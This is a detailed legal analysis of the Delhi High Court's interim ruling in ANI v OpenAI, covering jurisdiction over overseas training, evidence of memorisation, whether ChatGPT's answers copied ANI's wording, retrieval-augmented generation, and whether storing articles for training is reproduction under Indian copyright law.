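The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes OpenAI's central objection to the territorial finding: "The training claim admittedly concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India." OpenAI argues from this that access to content is not in itself an infringement, and that training on foreign servers falls outside Indian law.

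The first of these directly challenges Justice Bansal's chain. A chain can begin in India without the infringement beginning there, and the judge did not identify which exclusive right OpenAI exercises when it opens ANI's web page. *OpenAI反问印度法院* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, reports a related argument that accessing public content from India and transmitting it abroad does not mean the training took place in India.

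ANI told Reuters, which owns 26% of the agency, that Indian law applies because training starts with taking content from ANI's website in India. This is the same argument Ramanujan makes, and it does not resolve OpenAI's question about the infringing act. ANI's case would be stronger if it could show that OpenAI, or someone acting for it, had made even a temporary copy on a computer in India, because section 14 plainly covers storage there.

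OpenAI won the training claim because its training was found to be fair dealing. It has not challenged that finding, as 凤凰网科技 notes, but ANI has appealed against it. If the Bench sided with ANI on fair dealing and the territorial finding stood, OpenAI would lose its main defence to the training claim. If OpenAI won on territory, the claim would fail even if the training was not fair dealing.

### What the finding means for developers outside India

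For now, a foreign developer cannot keep an Indian training claim out of court by arguing that its servers are abroad. AZB & Partners read the ruling as covering cases in which the copyright owner is based in India and the AI service reaches Indian users. They add that a trial could still decide how much of the overseas training the Act governs.

The judge's reasons may apply more broadly than that reading suggests. If a chain of events that starts in India is enough, the Act could apply to a company that collected articles from Indian websites but never offered its chatbot to anyone in India. If the connection between training and output is essential, the Act covers OpenAI but not that company. An Indian court might have no practical way to enforce a judgment against such a company, but the Bench would still help developers by stating which of the two reasons matters.

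If the finding stands, its immediate effect on foreign developers depends on fair dealing. As long as Indian courts accept that defence for AI training, a developer that collects freely available articles may have to defend a lawsuit in Delhi but has a good chance of winning it. If the defence fails on appeal, the same developer could face injunctions and damages in one of its largest markets. It might also have to satisfy several countries' copyright laws for a single training run, because courts elsewhere could apply the same reasoning to articles collected from websites in their own countries.

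The Express Tribune reports that if OpenAI wins, Indian publishers could be unable to challenge offshore training in Indian courts. They could still sue in India over answers that copy their wording, since those answers are shown to users in India. They could also sue in the country where the training took place, under its law.

Indian developers would then be at a disadvantage. A company that trained a model in Bengaluru on ANI's articles would have to comply with the Copyright Act, while a competitor that used the same articles in California would not. Indian companies would have a reason to move their training abroad, which is close to the evasion that worried Justice Bansal. This is a good argument for Parliament to extend the Act to foreign training, but a weaker one for holding that the Act already applies, because the judge accepted that it does not reach beyond India.

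## Whether ChatGPT had memorised ANI's articles

After upholding jurisdiction, Justice Bansal considered the output claim. He asked first whether ChatGPT memorises ANI's articles and repeats them, and second whether its answers are close enough to the articles to infringe. He found against ANI on the first question, mainly because OpenAI had finished training its models before ANI published the articles it cited as examples.

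### Why a memorised article may be a copy

If a model has memorised an article, its parameters may count as a stored copy under section 14, and that copy would remain even if OpenAI deleted its training files. If ChatGPT then repeats the article in an answer, it also communicates the article to the public, another right section 14 reserves to the owner. Adarsh Ramanujan told the court that such an answer would infringe even if the memorisation was accidental.

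Lawyers disagree on whether the parameters themselves are a copy. Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argues that they are if the model has memorised the work, meaning that someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Regurgitation is a separate event, in which the model produces the text. On this view, a model can contain an article that no user ever sees, because the design of the whole system affects what it outputs.

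Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to take a more practical approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They consider that result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI developers, including Meta and Anthropic, in copyright cases. Justice Bansal did not need to choose between these views on the output claim, because he found that ANI's examples did not come from memorisation.

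### Repetition on subscribers' websites

ANI told the court that some of ChatGPT's answers copied its text exactly or almost exactly, and that memorisation was the cause. It added that OpenAI admits a model may repeat text verbatim when that text appears many times in the training data, which would make a news wire's reports especially likely to be repeated.

In *Explaining regurgitation*, Rijo (2026) identifies duplication as the strongest influence on how often models repeat training text, ahead of model size. If 200 newspaper sites carried ANI's metro report, training could adjust the model towards the same words 200 times, until the most likely next word at every step was the one ANI's reporter wrote. The effect would be weaker if subscribers edited the report or OpenAI removed duplicates before training. Removing duplicates does not always work, according to earlier research cited in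 *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025).

OpenAI replied that its models do not store their training data or access it after training. It called regurgitation a "rare glitch" that it was working to fix, and said ANI had not identified any instance involving ANI's articles. It also filed evidence that the same prompt produces different answers for different users. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model can give varied answers to most prompts and still repeat a strongly memorised passage.

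The amici gave ANI only limited support. Arul George Scaria said that memorised text appears mostly when someone deliberately tries to extract it. Ramanujan doubted that OpenAI's models retain their full training data, since a model predicts from patterns and does not need to store articles permanently. He accepted, however, that they might have memorised parts of ANI's work, and thought this more likely for basic facts and unique information, where there may be no general pattern to learn. By the final hearings, he thought ANI had not made out a case of memorisation, according to Sudheendra (2026) in *ANI v OpenAI*.

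If a model had memorised only one ANI report in a thousand, ANI could still complain about that report, so it did not need to prove that the models had memorised everything.

### The dates that decided the point

The judgment refers to nine examples in ANI's plaint but lists only eight. OpenAI counted 14 works and said that ANI had published all of them in August or September 2024. The earliest of the eight listed articles, published on 9 August 2024, is about the mother of the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra celebrating his Olympic silver medal. The latest, from 30 September 2024, quotes a former cricketer on India's chances against Pakistan.

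According to Justice Bansal, it was undisputed that the two models available to ANI before it sued had training cut-offs of April 2022 (GPT-4) and April 2024 (GPT-4o). If those dates are right, the first of the articles appeared more than three months after GPT-4o's cut-off, so neither model could have memorised any of them.

He attributed the examples to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead. In his view they were "in the nature of live links" and could not support a claim based on memorisation. He left open whether RAG infringes, because ANI had not pleaded that it does.

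This reasoning is sound for the articles in the examples, but it does not show that OpenAI's models had memorised none of ANI's articles. The agency had published a great deal of news before either cut-off, and the examples included none of it. A useful test would check whether ChatGPT reproduces the wording of older reports that many subscribers had carried. Sudheendra, agreeing with Ramanujan, points out that the tester would also have to switch off web search, so that any matching text could come only from the model. OpenAI's existing block would not be enough, since it covers only ANI's own site.

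Even if ChatGPT did not reproduce ANI's articles in a test, it might still have memorised them, because a filter can stop a model from displaying text that its parameters contain. OpenAI's internal records might help settle the question, so ANI's application for discovery is important to any trial.

The argument from dates may also be weaker for newer models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated code, lists June 2026 as the stated training cut-off for Anthropic's current models and for xAI's Grok 4.7. A model with that cut-off could have learned ANI's 2024 articles from subscribers' websites. If OpenAI's current models have similarly recent cut-offs, ANI could repeat its prompts with search switched off, and the dates would no longer rule out memorisation.

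### The cut-offs in OpenAI's own documents

OpenAI's published documents give different cut-off dates from the judgment. For GPT-4, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives September 2021 as the cut-off for the vast majority of the pre-training data, seven months before the date in the judgment. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page for developers gives 1 December 2023. That date seems wrong for the versions listed on the page, because OpenAI released them in March and June 2023. It may belong to a later version, since *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) gives cut-offs of April 2023 and December 2023 for two GPT-4 preview models.

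OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's pre-training data, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page for developers gives the same month. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company moved the cut-off from November 2023 to June 2024 on 29 January 2025. The judgment gives a cut-off of April 2024, which falls between those two dates. April 2024 also fits poorly with OpenAI's statement to the court that training data stops several months before a model's launch, because the first version of GPT-4o is dated 13 May 2024.

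An independent test supports the earlier date. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events and looked for when the answers became markedly worse. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, this happened at 29 October 2023. The model declined to answer 99% of the questions about later events.

These discrepancies do not fix the problem with ANI's examples. Even June 2024 is earlier than the first article, and OpenAI made that change after ANI had sued. If the October 2023 date is right, the first article came about nine months later, which helps OpenAI.

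A model can still be trained on some data from after its cut-off. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges in a footnote that both pre-training and post-training included a small amount of more recent data. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times between August and November 2024. Its January 2025 note implies that none of those updates moved the main cut-off, but a trial could establish whether they added any news text.

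### Figures from a book case and an image study

No one had tested ChatGPT on ANI's older articles, so the evidence on how often models memorise came from elsewhere. Justice Bansal quoted *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 American ruling in a suit by authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models. His judgment first attributed the passage to *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an error he corrected three days later.

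In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert tried to make the models repeat the plaintiffs' books and never obtained more than 50 tokens (counted as words and punctuation marks). The plaintiffs' expert obtained 50 tokens in 60% of tests on the Llama model most prone to regurgitation, but she also testified that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Justice Bansal concluded that even the plaintiffs' expert could extract only insignificant amounts.

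The 60% is the share of tests that succeeded, not the share of a book that the model repeated or how often ordinary users would see copied text. The result shows that an expert who searched one model for short memorised passages could find them fairly easily.

The finding is a poor guide to news. Fifty tokens are a tiny part of a novel but roughly 15% of a 300-word wire report, and could include its whole opening paragraph, so they may be a substantial part of the report. The result also partly reflects Meta's safeguards, which may differ from OpenAI's, because Meta had trained its models not to repeat memorised text.

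The other figure came from Scaria, who cited work by the law professor Matthew Sag. Researchers trying to extract training images from AI models had found that about 0.03% of the images they sampled were memorised. Most of the memorised images appeared more than 100 times in the training data.

That percentage does not apply to news text, because image generators and language models learn and reproduce different things. The finding about duplication is more relevant, and it favours ANI. Justice Bansal quoted the passage that mentions 100 duplicates, but he did not consider how often ANI's reports recur online in his findings on memorisation.

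### Newer measurements on books and news

More recent results for books are far higher. Rijo reports that in January 2026 Stanford researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and only about 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The longest unbroken passage in the study was 9,070 words. The results show that commercial models can retain very long texts, although a famous novel is an extreme case because so many copies and quotations of it exist online.

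The best measurements on news come from the American litigation between OpenAI and several publishers, including The New York Times. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, summarises tests by experts on both sides:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' works | 24 verbatim repetitions, or 0.00012% |
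| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | None in more than 68,000 answers |
| Deliberate attempts by OpenAI's expert, on 19 works | On average, 2.3% of each work's content |
| Deliberate attempts by three publishers' experts | Partial repetition of under 2.6% of works, averaging under 4.4% of each |

The publishers' experts also found very low rates in real conversations, between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words. For books, OpenAI puts the rate at no more than 0.00007% of conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

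This supports OpenAI's claim that regurgitation is rare in ordinary use. But the rates for real conversations depend on what people ask, and many conversations have nothing to do with news, so these rates do not measure how much news text the models retain. The deliberate tests come closer to measuring it, and their results are less reassuring for the owner of a large archive. If a model could partly repeat 2% of a million reports, that would be 20,000 reports, and copyright protects each of them separately.

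The figures come from a party's brief, and the publishers dispute the sample of conversations. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, alleging that the company had violated court orders and failed to preserve records of ChatGPT's answers (The New York Times, *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI*, 2026). In March a judge had ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million further records from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected books and news (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Those older records should be more informative about memorisation, because the filter could not have hidden it. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main claims (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

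### The song lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*

ANI's best foreign authority on memorisation was *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a November 2025 ruling by the Munich Regional Court. GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, complained that ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised training data and that this led to unlawful reproduction. It granted an injunction. According to Sudheendra, simple requests were enough to make ChatGPT produce a song's lyrics.

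The GEMA case weakens the think tank IGAP's argument in Delhi that memorised text appears only because users manipulate the system. It does not show that ChatGPT also reproduces memorised news without manipulation. Lyrics are short and appear in the same words on many websites, and people who ask for them want the exact text. Someone asking about a Cabinet decision usually wants the facts, which ChatGPT can give in other words. To match GEMA's evidence, ANI would have needed to show that ChatGPT repeated an article from before its training cut-off without looking it up.

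Justice Bansal did not discuss *GEMA* in his findings on memorisation. Sudheendra reports that the judge said during the hearings that he would not rely on foreign precedents, yet he quoted *Kadrey* at length. Quoting *Kadrey* but not discussing *GEMA* is hard to justify on the facts, since *GEMA* concerned ChatGPT itself and *Kadrey* concerned Meta's models. But following the Munich court would not have changed his conclusion about ANI's examples, because of their dates.

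The Munich judgment is a first-instance decision that OpenAI could appeal, and it is unclear whether it has become final. ANI can cite it at trial to show that a court has found memorisation in OpenAI's models, but cannot present it as settled German law.

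## Whether ChatGPT's answers copied ANI's wording

A chatbot's answer can infringe copyright whether the model memorised an article or retrieved it while answering. So after rejecting the memorisation argument, Justice Bansal compared ChatGPT's answers with ANI's articles and held, prima facie, that the answers did not substantially reproduce the articles. He was probably right about the two answers he examined, but some of his reasons would leave news agencies with little control over the interviews they publish.

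OpenAI also disputed that ANI owned the articles on its website. ANI submitted a sample of the agreement it signs with its personnel, which gives ANI the copyright in the articles, reports and interviews they produce. The judge accepted this for now and left any challenge to individual articles for trial.

### Why news gets thin protection

The leading Indian authority on copying is *R.G. Anand v. Deluxe Films* (1978), in which a playwright claimed that a film had copied his play. The Supreme Court held that anyone may use another author's theme, plot or historical facts, but infringes by taking the form, manner and arrangement in which that author expressed them, even with small changes. The court's "surest and the safest test" is whether someone who has read or seen both works gets the unmistakable impression that the second copies the first. Broad differences between the works count against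 infringement, and the claimant must prove copying with clear and cogent evidence.

A work must also be original. In *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak* (2008), a legal publisher sued over CD-ROMs containing its copy-edited versions of Supreme Court judgments. The Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which labour alone earns copyright. It required more than trivial skill and judgment, with some flavour of creativity. Spending a great deal to keep a reporter in Kashmir would therefore give ANI no rights over what the reporter finds out.

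ANI also relied on *Walter v. Lane* (1900), in which the House of Lords held that newspaper reporters who took down a public speech owned the copyright in their reports. Justice Bansal noted that the Supreme Court had considered that decision in *Modak* and found that the doctrine behind it was no longer valid.

He drew on two other cases about facts. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the United States Supreme Court reasoned that a person who reports a fact discovers it rather than creates it. In *Akuate Internet Services v. Star India* (2013), the Delhi High Court refused to let a broadcaster use copyright to control cricket scores that other companies sent as mobile alerts.

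Arul George Scaria wanted to go further and apply the merger doctrine. If people can express a fact or idea in only a few ways, the expression merges with it and copyright protects neither. The standard example is an American case about a jewelled pin in the shape of a bee. There are only a few ways to make one, so a monopoly on the design would amount to a monopoly on the idea. Scaria argued that news should therefore get only thin copyright protection, or none.

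Justice Bansal discussed the merger doctrine at length, then concluded that copyright does not protect facts and that copyright in news covers the form and manner of expression. Sudheendra finds this puzzling because it merely restates the ordinary rule, whereas merger would remove protection from the expression too. The criticism is fair, though the judge's failure to apply merger did not harm ANI. Merger suits single sentences better than news as a whole, because a sentence reporting that a court granted someone bail can be worded in far fewer ways than a long profile of that person.

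The judge held that a claimant must show closer similarity for news than for a song, because a reporter has less room to invent. So ANI can object only if a competitor copies its phrasing or the way it selected and arranged the material. This gives a news wire little protection, since its customers pay largely to get the facts quickly.

### The interview with Neeraj Chopra's mother

At the 2024 Olympics, Neeraj Chopra won silver in the javelin and Arshad Nadeem of Pakistan won gold. Chopra's mother spoke about the result in Hindi, and ANI published an English translation. At the hearings, ANI used this translation as its example and claimed that ChatGPT had copied it exactly or almost exactly.

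The first of the two prompts ANI typed into ChatGPT was "What did Neeraj Chopra's mother tell the media about the Pakistani gold medallist?" ChatGPT gave the substance of her remarks and added commentary. According to the Delhi High Court's judgment, the answer resembled ANI's article in essence because both described the same interview, but its expression was "quite dissimilar".

ANI then typed, "Please try to tell me exactly what she said". This time ChatGPT quoted her, introducing the quotation in its own words and following it with a paragraph of explanation that was not in ANI's article. The judge found that the only overlap was part of a quotation. ThePrint's *ANI v OpenAI exposes gaps in India’s copyright law* (2026) describes the overlap as a single line.

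ANI's full article was much longer than the extract in its plaint (the document that sets out its claim), and he also gave weight to the fact that ChatGPT reproduced none of the rest. He relied on decisions that compare works as a whole, including *Star India v. Leo Burnett* (2002), in which the Bombay High Court held that a plaintiff may not split its work into parts and compare those.

Whole-work comparison is a risky rule for news. Section 14 gives the owner control over "any substantial part" of a work, so a person who copies the best three paragraphs of a thirty-paragraph report may infringe even if the two texts look different overall. The Bombay judge seems to have recognised this problem, because in the passage Justice Bansal quoted, he left open whether copying one striking scene could amount to substantial copying of a film. The Chopra answer would probably not infringe under either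 approach, because one line of speech is a small part of the article. But whole-work comparison could also wrongly protect the operator of a chatbot that copied the opening paragraph of every ANI report.

### Who owns the words in an interview

Justice Bansal's second reason for rejecting the Chopra example was that the quotation did not belong to ANI. Section 17(cc) of the Copyright Act makes a person who delivers an "address or speech" in public the first owner of copyright in it. Applying what he called the underlying principle of that clause, he held that Chopra's mother was the first owner of her words and of the right to translate them. ANI had produced nothing to show that she had assigned those rights to it. Its sample agreement did not show an assignment, because it binds only the people who work for ANI.

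More than a year earlier, at the hearing of 22 April 2025, he had questioned whether someone else may reproduce excerpts from an exclusive interview, according to CMS.

Section 17(cc) is an awkward basis for the answer. The clause mainly settles disputes between a speaker and whoever employs the speaker or arranges the event. A reporter starts and steers an interview, and the public often hears it only because the reporter publishes it. By relying on the clause's principle, the judge seems to have accepted that its words do not cover an interview. He may not have needed the clause, because Section 17 begins with a general rule that the author of a work is its first owner, and ANI did not compose this woman's answers.

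The translation is a harder case because she spoke Hindi, so the English words were ANI's. The right to authorise a translation is separate from copyright in the resulting translation. For example, someone who pirates an authorised English edition of a novel copies the translator's sentences as well as the novelist's story. Choosing words for a translation can also require the skill and judgment needed under *Modak*, which simply taking down a speech may not.

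ANI made this point badly by arguing that OpenAI had infringed its exclusive right to translate the interview, a right it could hold only if it had acquired it from the speaker. The judge's answer defeats that argument but doesn't address the better one, that ChatGPT had copied English text written by ANI's translator. OpenAI would have a good reply, because there are few natural ways to translate a short, plain remark, and under the merger doctrine ANI might have no copyright in a single line. That reply would be weaker for a long translated interview.

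The ownership ruling matters well beyond this example, because seven of the eight article titles listed in the judgment contain quotations from politicians, cricketers or party officials. Few politicians will sign a copyright assignment before speaking to a reporter. If the speaker owns the words and has not assigned the copyright to ANI, the agency could complain about a chatbot repeating its quotations only on the basis of its translation, its selection of remarks or the text around them.

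### Whether "exactly" made the prompt adversarial

The judge called ANI's second prompt adversarial, adopting a computing paper's definition of such prompts as "carefully designed inputs that manipulate model outputs". He reasoned that ANI had used the word "exactly" to obtain a copy it could complain about.

Calling ANI's Chopra prompt "adversarial" stretches the term. Sudheendra points out that adversarial prompts normally contain instructions to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, or wear those safeguards down through repetition. A student who wanted to quote Chopra's mother accurately might type the same nine words as ANI. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that ANI told the model to reproduce articles "exactly", but the Chopra prompt asked for her mother's words and did not mention an article.

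The label also helped the judge distinguish *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich ruling on song lyrics. He noted that GEMA, the plaintiff, had excluded ChatGPT's online search and that non-adversarial prompts had produced the lyrics, whereas ANI had used "fairly detailed, repeated prompts". The Chopra example, however, used two short prompts. The judge also distinguished *GEMA* on the much stronger ground that ANI's articles appeared after the models' training had ended.

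ThePrint argues that copyright owners would struggle to prove copying if courts held careful prompts against them. Owners rarely have access to training data or chat logs, so they test a chatbot by typing prompts. The article adds that if an owner can extract protected text this way, so can anyone else willing to make the effort.

A prompt may show how likely ordinary users are to see copied text, which is relevant to harm, but it does not change whether the text is a copy. Justice Bansal did not treat the prompt as a reason to exclude ANI's evidence. He compared the second answer with the article and found that, even with the prompt, ANI had not obtained a substantial reproduction. Andres Guadamuz defends this part of the ruling in TechnoLlama's *Llama in India*. He thinks the prompt weakened ANI's case, because ANI asked for exact words and still did not get a copy of its article.

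The prompt could matter more in a case where the answer does copy an article, since a court would have to decide who was responsible. Sudheendra proposes that users should be liable when they defeat adequate safeguards, and developers when a simple prompt is enough. ANI's request would count as simple under that rule. Copyright owners would still need a court to adopt it, but this ruling gives them reason to keep records of simple prompts as well as more persistent attempts to get copied text.

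### Four headlines and seven unexamined examples

The last of ANI's nine examples began with the prompt "Give me the latest news updates from ANI News.in". ChatGPT replied with four items, credited each to ANI News and directed the user to ANI's website for more. The judge set ChatGPT's items beside ANI's headlines. The main part of each reads:

| ANI's headline | ChatGPT's item |
|---|---|
| "Delhi Court grants bail to Durgesh Pathak" | "AAP leader Durgesh Pathak has been granted bail by the Rouse Avenue court" |
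| "Indian indices opened in green" | "Indian stock markets saw a positive opening, buoyed by a global rally" |
| "Cabinet approves two corridors of Bangalore Metro Rail Project Phase-3 project" | "The Union Cabinet has approved Phase 3 of the Bangalore Metro Rail Project" |
| "Delhi HC issues notice to NADA on Bajrang Punia's plea" | "Wrestler Bajrang Punia has moved a petition to the Delhi High Court" |

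He found the wording substantially different, and he was right about the headlines. The metro item comes closest, since both versions give the length as 44.65 km and the number of stations as 31, but these are facts that can hardly be stated another way.

But comparing ChatGPT's items with ANI's headlines was at best an incomplete test of copying. The items contain details that the headlines lack, such as the global rally in the stock market item and the name of the court that granted bail. If the system fetched ANI's pages, those details probably came from the body of the stories. ANI had filed the full stories, and comparing ChatGPT's sentences with their opening paragraphs would have been a better test. The judge did conclude that there was no substantial similarity between the articles and the answers as wholes, but the only comparison he set out for this example was with the headlines.

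According to the Delhi High Court's judgment, ANI did not address the other seven examples in oral argument, so the judge declined to examine them. OpenAI's lawyers handed him a note arguing that none of the nine answers was identical or substantially similar to ANI's articles. He took the note on record and observed that ANI had not rebutted it.

ANI said its examples were illustrative and that there were many more, but it argued only one, which left the judge with one short quotation on which to find infringement. His general finding that ChatGPT's answers did not reproduce ANI's work therefore rests on two comparisons and an unanswered note from the other side. That is a reasonable way to decide an interim application, since ANI had to show copying, but the finding will carry little weight if ANI argues the other seven examples at trial.

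The omission may have hurt ANI's training claim too. Soumya Singh, a lawyer quoted in exchange4media's *OpenAI vs ANI*, reads the ruling as a signal that training may be fair dealing if the outputs show no substantial reproduction, memorisation or regurgitation. If that is right, a publisher that objects to training also needs good evidence about the model's answers.

### *Meltwater*, *Infopaq* and *Cohere*

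ANI and the Digital News Publishers Association relied on foreign cases about news. Justice Bansal distinguished these cases mainly because they involved verbatim copying, which he had not found in ChatGPT's answers.

In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a media-monitoring company scraped Associated Press articles and sent excerpts to its subscribers. A federal court in New York rejected its fair use defence. ANI cited the case to show that a computer program that summarises articles without adding commentary does not transform them. The Delhi judge replied that Meltwater did not use a language model and had reproduced 33 articles verbatim. But he also described what subscribers received as excerpts, so *Meltwater* fits poorly with the idea that a claimant must compare whole articles.

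The European cases raise the same difficulty. In *Infopaq* (2009), the European Union's Court of Justice held that an eleven-word extract could be protected if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. In *Newspaper Licensing Agency v. Meltwater* (2010), the High Court in London found that Meltwater had infringed by copying headlines and extracts. The judge distinguished both cases because the defendants had copied text word for word. That reason fits the four headlines, which ChatGPT had rewritten, but it fits the Chopra quotation less well because some words did match, so he needed his other reasons there.

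*Advance Local Media v. Cohere* is closest to ANI's case, because the publishers alleged that Cohere's models delivered copies of their articles through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They listed 75 examples and alleged that 50 were verbatim. The New York court refused to dismiss part of the claim before trial. ANI cited the decision to argue that a summary may infringe if it substitutes for the article. Justice Bansal answered that a court considering dismissal decides only whether a claim should go forward, and that those publishers had far stronger examples than ANI. Both points are correct, but the other 25 examples were not alleged to be verbatim, and he did not say whether a close summary could infringe under Indian law.

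ChatGPT's summaries of novels have caused OpenAI more trouble. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, also in New York, refused to dismiss authors' claims about ChatGPT's outputs, relying on two answers about George R.R. Martin's books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). He found that one summary conveyed the feel of the original by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025). This would not help ANI much, because Martin invented his plots while ANI reports real events, and in *R.G. Anand* India's Supreme Court listed themes and plots among the things no one can own.

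ANI also cited an American music case, *Positive Black Talk v. Cash Money Records* (2004), for the idea of "probative similarity", meaning resemblance that suggests copying. The judge considered this test for songs unsuitable for news. It would have added little anyway if ChatGPT fetched ANI's page, because no one would need to infer that it used the article. The dispute would be about how much of the wording it took.

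### What the judge decided about RAG

ANI's lawyers raised ChatGPT's search function only during argument. According to Sudheendra, they told the judge on 20 March 2026 that the function infringes copyright and draws readers and revenue away from ANI's website. Adarsh Ramanujan responded that ANI had not pleaded retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and that the question should go to trial.

Justice Bansal made two statements about RAG that seem at first to conflict. While discussing memorisation, he noted that ANI had not pleaded whether RAG outputs infringe. In his conclusion, he wrote that the outputs ChatGPT had generated using RAG did not infringe, because they were not substantially similar to ANI's works.

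Press and legal commentary is split on whether the judge ruled on RAG outputs. Bar and Bench's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news* reported that they do not infringe, and Chambers' *Delhi High Court's ANI v OpenAI Shaping AI Copyright Law in India* likewise describes the judge as having compared them with ANI's reports. TechnoLlama considers the issue left for trial. The best reading is in Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, which separates the technique from the examples. The judge provisionally found that these particular answers did not infringe because they lacked similarity to ANI's reports, but he did not decide whether RAG outputs in general can infringe. His reasoning would not protect an answer that reproduced five paragraphs of an ANI report.

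The Decoder also reports that the judge said RAG outputs could qualify as "communication to the public", but neither of the judge's two statements on RAG contains that remark. The Act defines the phrase broadly enough to include making a work available for people to see at places and times they choose individually, which seems to fit a chatbot that displays an ANI paragraph on request. Guadamuz thinks RAG is not communication to the public. Even if he is wrong, ANI would have to show that the answer contained a substantial part of its work.

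RAG makes a temporary copy of an article before answering. Comparing the answer with the article cannot settle whether that copy was lawful, and the judge's finding of fair dealing concerned storage for training, not this temporary copy.

Before the ruling, Sudheendra argued that RAG is non-expressive use because the system converts documents into vectors. Non-expressive use takes only patterns, such as the statistical relationships between words. The vectors can help a search component find a relevant page, but the model then receives the page's text and writes an answer for a person to read. A quotation from an interview can therefore pass from ANI's website into ChatGPT's reply. Sudheendra is more persuasive on lost traffic. Copyright does not guarantee a publisher readers, and if an answer takes only facts, the publisher has lost readers to lawful competition.

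To get a ruling on RAG, ANI would probably have to amend its plaint, and it should also find stronger examples. These are difficult to find because OpenAI has blocked ANI's website. When Sudheendra asked ChatGPT for updates using only ANI as a source, it replied that it could not provide them. ANI could instead test whether ChatGPT finds ANI's reports on subscribers' websites and how closely it follows their wording.

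## Whether storing articles for training is copying

After finding no infringement in ChatGPT's answers, Justice Bansal considered the files OpenAI saves for training. Section 14(a)(i) of the Copyright Act gives the owner of a literary work the exclusive right to reproduce it. The judge held, prima facie, that a developer that saves an ANI report, trains a model on it and then deletes the file has reproduced the report.

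ANI had not identified a single article that OpenAI used for training, and the judge wrote that the plaint gave him no factual foundation for finding infringement on this claim. He considered the question anyway because OpenAI had admitted in its written submissions, including its replies to both amici, that it stores ANI's works at least temporarily during training. Intepat points out that his analysis rests on that admission rather than on proof that particular articles were in the training data.

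### The argument that a training file is not a reproduction

OpenAI did not deny making copies. Its counsel, Amit Sibal, argued that section 14 is not aimed at copies of this kind and asked the judge to interpret it by its purpose instead of literally. He described storage as an intermediate step, since no person reads the files and the model has no access to them after training. In OpenAI's account, training takes only the "non-expressive elements" of a report, such as its grammar, syntax and linguistic patterns. Nobody owns the rule that an English verb usually follows its subject, so on this argument a company that learns only such rules has taken nothing that belongs to ANI.

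Arul George Scaria agreed and called training a non-expressive use. He also warned that small Indian companies would struggle to build models if developers needed a licence from every copyright holder. That concern may be a good reason to permit training, but it has little bearing on what "reproduce" means.

Scaria and the start-up Flux Labs also argued from the text of Section 14(a)(i), which describes the right to reproduce a work as "including the storing of it in any medium by electronic means". Because "storing" follows "including", they read it as part of the right to reproduce rather than a separate right, and concluded that storage alone does not infringe. Flux Labs added that the purpose of copyright is to keep works from circulating in public without permission, and that a file on a closed server does not circulate.

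Mahajan (2025), in *ANI v. Open AI*, defended a similar reading a year before the ruling. She distinguishes the storage medium, such as a hard drive, from the form of the work, which is its wording. She argues that Indian courts find reproduction only where someone has copied the form, and that their rulings on music services in *MySpace* and *Tips Industries* treat storage as infringing when it gives others access to the work. She expected the storage issue to favour OpenAI.

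OpenAI also argued that ANI's articles are a minuscule share of its training data. This argument is weak because section 14 protects any substantial part of the owner's work, however large the defendant's collection is. The Federation of Indian Publishers made the same objection.

### The argument that the first file infringes

ANI's side relied on the breadth of the statute. Rajshekhar Rao, for the Digital News Publishers Association, stressed the phrases "any material form" and "any medium", neither of which requires the copy to be readable by humans. The Indian Music Industry argued that the right to reproduce a work includes the right to store it, whatever the purpose. The Federation of Indian Publishers pointed out that the Act has no specific exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works.

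Adarsh Ramanujan, the other amicus, supported ANI on this issue. He thought storing an article even once would infringe, whether or not OpenAI later deleted the file. He also considered OpenAI's reason for storing it irrelevant, because section 51 defines infringement without reference to intention.

ANI answered the non-expressive use argument by telling the judge that training uses only the expression in its articles, not the events they report. This is an overstatement, since models plainly learn facts too, but the argument has some merit. Training depends on the reporter's exact wording, so a bare list of the facts would not serve the same purpose. ANI also said that OpenAI does not separate the expressive parts of an article from the rest before feeding it to the model.

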